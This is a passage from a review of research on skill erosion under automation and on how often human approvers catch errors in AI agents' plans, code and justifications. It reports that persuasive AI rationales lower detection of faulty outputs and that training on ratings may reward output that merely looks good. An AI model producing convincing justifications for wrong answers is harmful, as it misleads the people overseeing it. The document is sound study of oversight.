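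Until then the arrangement had seemed to work. The 2018 paper points out that the effect on skills may not be obvious while the system is running. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the case, traces how this happened. As people relied more on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, to maintaining their own competence and to checking its output. Managers became complacent too, and the erosion could continue without either group acknowledging it. The process reinforces itself, because people who check less are also less likely to notice that they have lost the ability to check.

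Penttinen adds in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that losing a skill isn't always bad, because an organisation has to let obsolete skills go to get the benefits of the technology. The loss becomes a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough, and reserved execution puts people in that position.

This case covers one firm, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. Over ten years, experienced staff could have left and been replaced by people who had never done the work by hand, so some of the accountants may never have had the skills they seem to have forgotten. The case is stronger evidence that skill loss can stay hidden than of how quickly it develops.

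### Two studies of colonoscopy

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems now analyse the video live and draw a box around anything suspicious. Two studies have measured how well doctors perform without this help after they have worked with it. One is a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in 2025. The other is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo is an author of both.

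| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Compared the three months before AI arrived with the three months after | Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again |
| Doctors | 19, each with at least 2,000 colonoscopies behind them | Six with more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven with 100 to 1,000 |
| Procedures | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, of which 1,739 with AI |
| Exposure when tested | AI still in use on other days | AI removed |
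| Measure | Share of procedures that found an adenoma | Share that found a polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Result without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Less experienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after. Neither change significant |

The Norwegian and Polish studies measured performance under different conditions, so the Norwegian result isn't a failed replication. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, and the study looked at the days without it. The Norwegian doctors were tested after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the system. That is plausible, but their trial can't confirm that skills declined and then recovered, because they never measured unaided performance during the months when the doctors were using AI.

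A loss that comes and goes like this may be a loss of effort rather than skill. Lenharo reports that the Polish researchers think continuous exposure to AI makes clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. Such doctors may still be able to recognise an adenoma but look less carefully on days without AI. The result is the same for the patient, but a hospital's refresher course would do little for doctors who already know what an adenoma looks like.

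The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to depend on the AI, in which case they should do just as well without it. It didn't raise their detection rate, which was 26.7% with the system on. Some found its sound signal disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it.

The measures also differ, as the Norwegian one ignores very small polyps. AI helps partly by finding these, so the measure would not show a decline in doctors' ability to spot them. But very small polyps seldom become dangerous, so a measure that leaves them out may be closer to what matters for patients. The Norwegian measure also relies on doctors estimating the size of each polyp by eye, whereas the Polish measure requires a laboratory to confirm what the doctor removed.

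One weakness of the Polish design is that detection depends heavily on who the patients are. In the first two Norwegian phases, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients who came for follow-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, and in 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If the Polish clinics' unaided procedures included somewhat fewer high-risk patients after the change, for example because staff preferred to book them on days with AI, detection would fall even if the doctors performed just as well. Statistical adjustment can correct only for the differences that researchers record.

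Chance may also explain part of the six-point drop in the Polish study. If the procedures were split about evenly between the two periods, the margin of error is roughly four and a half points either way, so the true drop could be as small as one or two points. In the Norwegian trial, chance could instead have hidden a real rise. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 procedures in each phase for each experience group, which they expected to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. By the standard formula, that holds only if the two groups are pooled, but the trial analysed them separately.

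The trial had a better chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. By the same formula, that chance was nearly 90% for the experienced doctors and about 60% for the less experienced, some of whom did very few procedures in the last phase (one did only 14). The true chances are somewhat lower because the same doctor's procedures tend to be similar. The trial's margin of error still allows for a drop of about five percentage points in the experienced group. Results also varied widely between doctors. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better, and one doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%.

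The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement, from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly reflects a change in who did the procedures. Three doctors with below-average rates did only 56 procedures between them in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Adjusting for which doctor did each procedure removes almost all of the gain.

Longer follow-up tentatively suggests no lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. But doctors also learn from ordinary experience over three years, which could mask a loss of skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs and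 doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

Together, the two studies suggest only that doctors may do worse without AI during a period when they normally have it, possibly within three months. There is no good evidence that the effect persists after the AI is gone. The Polish study is the relevant one for the supervisor at the water plant, since nobody plans to take the agent away, but it is also the weaker study. The doctors in both countries also delegated much less than the supervisor does. They steered the camera and watched the whole video themselves, while the AI only pointed things out.

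### Skills that never formed

Everyone in the colonoscopy studies could do the job before AI arrived. Someone who starts work after the agent arrives may never learn to do it. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial that the AI company Anthropic ran with 52 software engineers. According to Lenharo, all the engineers did a basic coding task with access to the web and to instructions, and half also had an AI assistant that the researchers prompted them to use. On a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, the engineers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions that asked them to diagnose errors in code, which is the skill a person reviewing an agent's code needs most.

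Because the researchers assigned people at random, the assistant is the likely cause of the gap. The cause is less certain for the Polish drop and the accountants. However, the trial was small and tested people right after a single task. It can't show whether engineers who use AI every day catch up after a few months, or whether a lower quiz score leads to worse reviewing.

The results for the less experienced Norwegian doctors are a second, weaker piece of evidence. With AI on, their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. The researchers had expected the improvement to last after the AI was turned off, as it would if the boxes had taught the doctors where to look, but they found no lasting gain. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Lenharo that people who perform well with AI are "basically borrowing skills" from it, which describes these doctors well.

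The trial's flat result could also mean that the AI held back these doctors' learning. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and a newcomer might be expected to improve in that time. The trial had no group of similar doctors who worked without AI throughout, so nobody can tell whether the AI held them back. They might not have improved without it either, since another study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that trainees' detection rates stay level after their first 300 procedures.

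The main practical difference between skill decay and never-acquired skill is how an organisation can detect them. It can detect decay by comparing people's scores with their own earlier ones. That comparison will miss a skill someone never acquired, because their score hasn't dropped, so the organisation also needs an outside standard.

The two also differ in how easily people can recover. In an early experiment that Tatel recounts, a psychologist named Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained over just 11 days. Early studies like this one, with very few subjects, agreed that relearning takes less time than learning, an advantage newcomers don't have.

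The reassuring findings may also stop being true as people who never acquired the skills replace those who did. Casner and colleagues warn that their result on hand-flying assumes pilots who mastered it at the start of their careers, and that it may not hold if airlines cut back on that training. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, sees the same split among programmers, with senior engineers often working faster and better with AI while junior ones lose the chance to learn by working alongside them. An organisation could therefore get good results from its deciders for years and discover only when the experienced ones retire that their successors never learned the skills.

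### Which abilities are fragile

In the table below, "strong" means many studies agree. "Moderate" means there is a randomised experiment, or more than one study with similar results. "Weak" means the study design doesn't rule out other explanations, or the studies conflict.

| Ability | How well it seems to last | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handling controls and scanning instruments, once well learned | Durable, with some rust | Moderate. Two studies of pilots agree, but a larger one reports a loss of fine-motor skill |
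| Physical procedures that a person has stopped using | Fades over months. Half the gain in accuracy is gone after about six and a half | Strong for complete disuse, untested for people who approve AI's work |
| Keeping one's place in a procedure | Fragile | Moderate. One study measured the loss after four months without flying, and another found frequent errors in pilots used to automation |
| Noticing that something is wrong | Durable when the instruments look odd | Weak. 16 pilots, no earlier scores |
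| Working out what is wrong | Fragile | Weak. The same 16 pilots |
| Doing the calculations behind a plan | Fragile in beginners, who also get slower | Moderate. One randomised experiment with students, in which scores also fell among those who practised |
| Routine office tasks after a decade of automation | Fragile, and the loss can stay hidden | Weak. One firm |
| Spotting polyps without AI | May dip while AI is in regular use. No clear loss after its removal | Weak. The studies conflict and differ in design |
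| Understanding a task first learned with AI | Often forms incompletely | Moderate. One randomised trial with an immediate quiz |
| Judging whether a finished plan is sound | Unknown | None of these studies measured it |

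## How often do people catch errors in plans and documents drafted by AI?

Some experiments have tested how well people judge a finished plan, which none of the studies of fading skills measured. These experiments give people work with a known fault and count how many notice it. Most are from 2025 and 2026, but airline pilots faced a similar test in the 1990s.

### A bad route around a storm

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a computer tool for rerouting a flight around bad weather. Ten pilots drew every route themselves, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten could do both, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with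 the original one.

In one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer suggested a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it sent the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose this path, compared with three of those who could ask for a route and four of those who received one automatically. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is correct, but chance could easily produce a difference of four pilots to one.

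Another case gives firmer evidence that the computer's suggestion changed how pilots thought. The suggested route was reasonable, and 18 of the 20 pilots with access to computer-generated routes took it. Only two of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose the same one, and six went further from the storm. Drawing the route leg by leg required these ten to zoom in on the point where it turned towards the destination, where they could see how close it came to the bad weather. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a national map, where it seemed fine.

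Layton and colleagues don't think "overreliance" explains much. In the San Antonio case, nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion also worked out a different kind of route in detail, more pilots than in either of the other groups. But several of them held the alternative to a stricter standard than the suggestion. They rejected the western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence, then accepted the computer's eastern route by default, without considering how uncertain the forecast was there. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

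The tool also prevented mistakes. In a third case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose a southern one into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with more help chose the better northern route. The errors that people accept from a computer therefore have to be weighed against the ones they would make without it.

### Programmers and silent defects

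In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to reserved execution. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in two others, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing the work over.

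Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it (79%), they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Carelessness explains few of these misses. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did some checking beyond what the experiment required, but much of it couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

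| What the person did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced output that showed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Tested for the right risk and fixed the defect | 26 |
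| Fixed the defect in another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

General checking is also the most likely mistake at the water plant. The supervisor could subtract 22.5 from 60 and find the agent's arithmetic correct, but would find the fault only by asking how old the figure of 60 is and then testing the water. Unlike these programmers, an approver can refuse work without knowing how to repair it. If recognising the defect counts as catching it, people caught 32 of 71, or 45%.

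Detection rates varied widely between defects. Nine of 12 people found the missing refunds, but only one of 12 noticed that a timetable function merged back-to-back classes. Average confidence was high on both tasks, at 4.5 and 4.1. A different choice of defects could easily have produced an overall rate of 20% or 60%.

Programming skill predicted who caught the defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The percentages for beginners and advanced programmers are imprecise because those groups had only six and seven people. If people need to be able to do a task to review it well, an organisation's reviewers should catch fewer errors as their own skills fade. This study shows only a correlation between skill and catching errors, because it compared different people at one point in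 time.

People may also stay alert only briefly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because the 11 tasks came from only six people. Chance probably also accounts for part of the drop. People who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed about 39%, so if alertness simply wore off, performance should return to roughly that level instead of dropping to 9%.

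Participants improved after they saw their results halfway through, from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. They chose better tests and understood the results better, but didn't check more often. One participant said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The first-round figure may therefore better reflect how deciders perform when they have no reason to suspect a fault. The improvement suggests that training could help, although practice with the tasks may also have contributed.

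### Judging with the AI's answer in view

In the largest of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions with known answers. The questions included whether an AI had lied in a conversation, whether a factual claim was right and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In a third arrangement, Google's Gemini broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the group's answer.

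Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% for people working alone to 61.7% with Sonnet's answers and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested by itself, accuracy fell from 36.7% without assistance to 20.6% with Sonnet's answers. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help.

The average stayed level because seeing Sonnet's answers helped people on the questions it got right almost as much as it hurt them on the questions it got wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet by itself would get 653 right and 347 wrong. People working alone would correctly answer about 127 of those 347, whereas people who saw Sonnet's answers would get about 71, a loss of 56. On the 653 questions Sonnet got right, they would gain about 48 correct answers. The losses matter more for oversight, because an organisation needs a reviewer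 for the questions Sonnet gets wrong and can get the other answers without one.

When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters often missed the right one. Among raters who picked an answer from the list, only 11% chose correctly in a set of questions about lying, and 16% in a set about which reply suited a conversation better. With at most three options, choosing at random would have been right at least a third of the time. The researchers had shuffled the answers and hidden Sonnet's ranking, so raters weren't simply following it. The written rationales may have steered them by making wrong answers more convincing.

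The questions about unsafe plans are the closest to an approval decision. People working alone recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, while those who had Sonnet's answers recognised 81.2% and those who had Gemini's subtasks recognised 84.9%. People with Sonnet's help missed about 19% of unsafe plans, compared with about 10% for people working alone. Assisted raters were also better at recognising safe plans, so they may have become readier to call a plan safe. That would let more unsafe plans through but also lead to fewer safe plans being rejected.

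Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They recruited the groups separately and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. For the unsafe plans, the unassisted figure comes from only 11 raters. Both drops of about 15 points also use the same unassisted answers as their baseline, so they are not fully independent. However, if the unassisted group were generally more able, it should have done better on every kind of question. It did better where the model was wrong and worse where the model was right, as one would expect if assistance pulled people towards the model's answers.

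Also, "wrong" refers to the answer the model gave when tested alone, which wasn't always the answer raters saw. For two sets of factual questions, the tested model could search the web but the assistant couldn't. The drop is therefore a rough measure of how often people followed bad advice.

### Editing a plan and doubting a score

Perhaps people would catch more errors if they could change the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants and an agent based on GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time. The agent planned six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a trip. Three of its plans were flawed. For instance, the currency plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it would skip one of them.

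Most people trusted the flawed plans. Among those who couldn't edit them, between 3% and 21% expressed distrust, depending on the plan and the group. Editing slightly improved the currency plan, raising its average quality from 2 to about 2.4 out of 5 and the share of correct outcomes from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it lowered the quality of all three good plans from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. One participant commented, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

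Some participants also approved or corrected each action as the agent carried out its plan. This helped most with the trip, where the plan was sound but the agent often picked an itinerary that broke the user's instructions. Supervision raised the share of trips that came out right from 3–6% to 22–23%, so most were still wrong. Experienced staff might do much better, because the participants were members of the public using an unfamiliar interface, and some flaws depended on rules they had just learned in a tutorial.

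In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had twelve experts with teaching experience score 12 educational videos on ten qualities, from factual accuracy to pacing. The experts then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had planted 26 usable errors by moving the AI's score at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

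The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught bigger errors more often, flagging 55% of the four-point errors and 29% of the two-point ones. But they revised their own ratings only 21% of the time when they saw a planted error, not much more than the 17% when the AI was right.

Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. The experts had already scored the video themselves, so keeping their own score was the right response to a bad AI score. A supervisor who doubted an order and signed it anyway would be more worrying, but the experiment can't show how often that happens because nobody had to approve or refuse anything.

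### Letting errors through

Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 plans and 50 of them are faulty. A decider who catches 36.7% of the faulty plans stops about 18 and lets about 32 through. At a catch rate of 20.6%, the decider stops about 10 and lets about 40 through. Catch rates from the other studies would give quite different numbers.

| Where the rate comes from | Share caught | Faulty plans that get through |
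|---|---|---|
| Raters working alone, on questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 32 |
| The same questions, with Sonnet's answers in view | 20.6% | 40 |
| Raters working alone, on unsafe plans | 89.7% | 5 |
| Unsafe plans, with Sonnet's answers in view | 81.2% | 9 |
| Programmers with silent defects, first round | 27.8% | 36 |
| Programmers with silent defects, second round | 51.4% | 24 |
| Teaching experts with planted scores | 44% | 28 |

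The range from 5 to 40 is too wide to use any one rate as a forecast. The comparison between 32 and 40 also needs care, because the raters who caught 36.7% never saw an AI's answer. They worked out their own, which happened to be right where Sonnet was wrong. A supervisor at the water plant would be in a similar position if they calculated a dose independently and then compared it with the agent's order. A supervisor who reads the order first is closer to the 20.6% case, though the raters had several answers to compare and the supervisor has one.

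A lower catch rate can be acceptable if the AI makes fewer mistakes. If the rate falls from 36.7% to 20.6%, about a quarter more faults get through, so an agent that produced 40 faulty plans instead of 50 would make up for the drop. But better AI may also make people check less. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters who knew their AI was about 75% accurate did better than those who knew theirs was about 85% accurate, because they spent longer on each application and checked the AI's claims.

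The same example shows why approval rates, such as the share of a coding agent's permission requests that users grant, are hard to interpret. A perfect reviewer would approve 950 of the 1,000 plans, or 95%. A reviewer who caught only 20.6% of the faults and refused nothing else would approve 99%. Without knowing how many plans deserved refusal, a manager couldn't tell from a 99% approval rate whether the reviewer was careless or the agent was very good.

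False alarms also take up time. If a decider behaved like the teaching experts, they would stop 22 of the 50 faulty plans but also question 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only about one in five of their objections would be justified, and colleagues might start to ignore them.

### Why real approvals may differ

Real deciders have more reason to be careful than study participants do. The online raters in the Shi study earned $15 for about an hour's work, and one programmer in the Dissanayake study said they would have checked more if the tasks hadn't "felt low stakes". A shift supervisor is responsible for a town's drinking water and knows the plant. But people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about their everyday work said they check less when they are in a hurry, and a supervisor may have other orders waiting.

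Faults were also much more common in the experiments than would be acceptable at work. Sonnet was wrong on about a third of the questions, and the coding agent produced faulty code in four of every six tasks. As in the older automation experiments, people had reason to expect another fault. Rare faults are easier to miss, so people may catch a smaller share of them at work than they did in the laboratory.

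The experiments also tested a single check, whereas at work several people and programs may review the same plan. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) analysed the messages from three real X-ray experiments that a scientist ran with a team of AI agents. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, human or AI. This suggests that one reviewer may catch an error that another missed, but the figure covers only errors that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many everyone missed.

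How often people catch errors may depend most on the kind of error. Researchers need errors that participants could in principle find, so Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that experts could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. The outdated alkalinity figure at the water plant is this kind of error, because nobody could detect it from the order alone.

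## What does an AI-written justification do to the reader's judgement?

The supervisor at the water plant has the order and the agent's page of reasons for it. But the agent based both on the same outdated alkalinity figure, so the reasons support the order whether or not it is safe.

### Reasons with the same source as the plan

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose 5% of the agent's plans are faulty. Once the supervisor has read a convincing page of reasons, the chance of a fault is:

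P(faulty | convincing) = P(convincing | faulty) × 0.05 ÷ [P(convincing | faulty) × 0.05 + P(convincing | sound) × 0.95]

The vertical bar means "given that". If 90% of faulty plans and 90% of sound plans come with convincing reasons, the probability that a plan with convincing reasons is faulty is 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.855), or 5%, the same as before the supervisor read the reasons. The supervisor has learned something about how the agent writes, but has no new evidence about whether this plan is faulty.

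Suppose the supervisor has an independent check, such as a fresh alkalinity reading and a jar test, that passes 98% of sound plans and 30% of faulty ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 931 of the 950 sound ones pass and so do 15 of the 50 faulty ones. So 15 of the 946 plans that pass are faulty, or about 1.6%. A supervisor who has only the page of reasons, but gives it as much weight as this check, will believe the risk is 1.6% when it is still 5%.

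A check is independent only if it uses information the agent didn't use. Having a second AI review the same file doesn't count, because it would start from the same alkalinity figure.

Reasons that are equally convincing for sound and faulty plans are an extreme case. Suppose 5% of plans are faulty, and the AI's reasons convince readers for 95% of sound plans and 85% of faulty ones. A plan whose reasons convince the reader would then still have a 4.5% chance of being faulty. Training may also narrow the gap between how often the reasons convince readers for sound plans and for faulty ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that when people can't judge a model's output reliably, training on their ratings may reward output that only looks good.

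### A case for either answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) show in *Confirmation Bias* how easily a model can argue for a wrong answer. In their first experiment, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Half first read a language model's arguments for both answers, and then everyone questioned a model freely. People who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. Overall, they answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't significant. The model alone scored 75%.

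People could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. On average, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong, so wrong answers still misled them. Some of the difference arose because the model didn't always argue for its original answer. Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model had originally got it wrong, and in 20 of them the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation.

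Showing people more than one answer had weaker effects in other studies. Jain and colleagues' raters did no better and no worse when they saw opposing arguments about whether a sentence was accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy fell sharply on the questions the model got wrong.

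A separate problem is that the reasons a system gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used one model to classify photographs of skin and then another, GPT-4V, to write the explanations, so the explanations can't have driven the classifications. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape, colour and border as signs of melanoma. It rarely invented a sign, but it often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to see.

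Sánchez similarly criticizes explanations computed after a prediction. They only approximate what the model did, a small change to the input can alter them, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

Readers may be better able to catch a model's mistakes when it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 diagnose 20 radiology cases in several formats. When it reasoned step by step, every wrong diagnosis came with a faulty explanation, so a careful reader had an error to find. In the other formats, some wrong diagnoses came with correct explanations. This doesn't prove that the written steps determined the diagnosis. And even an accurate report of the agent's reasoning wouldn't protect the water plant, because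 the agent really did rely on an alkalinity of 60.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

A decider who can't tell whether a plan is sound should hold it until they find out. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still decline to answer when they are unsure and an AI's answer is available. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Participants could decline any question. The researchers chose details that their model was unlikely to know, and its answers were almost always wrong.

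In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The last experiment comes closest to approving work that AI has prepared, because the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. Some participants also gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

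| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI's answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI's answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

With AI, the share of right answers fell from 27% to 7%, so people must have accepted wrong answers even to some questions they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people also felt surer with AI. When no money was at stake, their confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100 with it and 29.6 without it.

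Money doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the AI's answer, and in the experiments where consulting the AI was optional, people consulted it less. But people with AI still declined far less often than people without it. The stakes were tiny, so larger ones might help more.

Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people become as unwilling to decline when the AI is usually right. In that case, following it would often be sensible. Short answers were enough to produce the effect, but the experiment provides little evidence about long justifications because the researchers had told the model to answer briefly.

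### Explanations, verdicts and evidence

Jain and colleagues asked raters to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers separated these parts of the justification by showing different combinations to different groups of raters. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where its verdict was right about 60% of the time.

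Raters who saw the quotations, the reasoning and the verdict gained most when the assistant was right, scoring 86% compared with 71.3% for raters working alone. But they did significantly worse than raters working alone when the assistant was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw only search results and quotations scored 79.3% when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% for raters working alone.

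The harm seems to come from a verdict that looks well supported. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people, but neither a verdict alone nor reasoning without a verdict did significant harm. Each group had only about 72 raters, so smaller harms could have gone unnoticed. The harm occurred even though the researchers had warned raters in several places that the assistant could be misleading.

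The benefit of the quotations didn't last. In a later round, the raters' unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and a display that included the verdict and confidence score made them less accurate. An organisation that tests AI-written justifications on new staff may therefore get a result that no longer applies to them a few months later.

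Xu and colleagues compared a written explanation with a prediction alone. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, with help from an AI that was right on 10 of every 12 photographs.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| The same with a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

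Because the AI was usually right, the explanation raised average accuracy by 7.7 points, while the bare prediction raised it by 4.8. An organisation that looked only at the average would add the explanation. If the same effects held at the water plant, and 50 in every 1,000 plans were faulty, adding reasons to a bare recommendation would lead to about 46 more correct judgements on the 950 sound plans and about three fewer on the 50 faulty ones. Each correct judgement on a sound plan avoids an unnecessary delay, so the reasons would be worth adding only if missing a fault did less harm than about 14 such delays, and acidic drinking water almost certainly does more.

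### Research that starts from the answer

People who check an AI's justification can still become more confident in a wrong answer. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each. The freelancers read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Afterwards they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, though the increase was smaller when the answer was wrong. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among freelancers who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

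The researchers suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. Similarly, a supervisor who confirmed the turbidity reading and the similar storms could become more confident in the order without testing the alkalinity.

Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model, but they did no better than the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. At the water plant, an agent that didn't notice how old its alkalinity figure was would be unlikely to list it as something to check.

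Besides confirmation bias, the difficulty of the questions could also explain the misplaced confidence, since honest research may sometimes have pointed to the wrong answer. Ten people who researched the questions without any AI scored 73% on average, about the same as the people who had it. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 freelancers with AI, and two scored lower than nearly all of them. A larger group without AI could show how much of the misplaced confidence comes from reading the model's answer first.

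### Training and expertise

Knowing about these risks doesn't remove them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

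Physicians offered sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered some flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

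The training may still have helped. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken it, so nobody knows how much worse untrained physicians would have done. The problem may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

Experience in the subject gives some protection against wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Xu and colleagues found that 153 primary care physicians didn't lose accuracy when the AI was wrong, but they had little to lose, because their first diagnosis was right only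 11.5% of the time without AI. Medical students deferred to wrong advice on the same task more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that experience helps.

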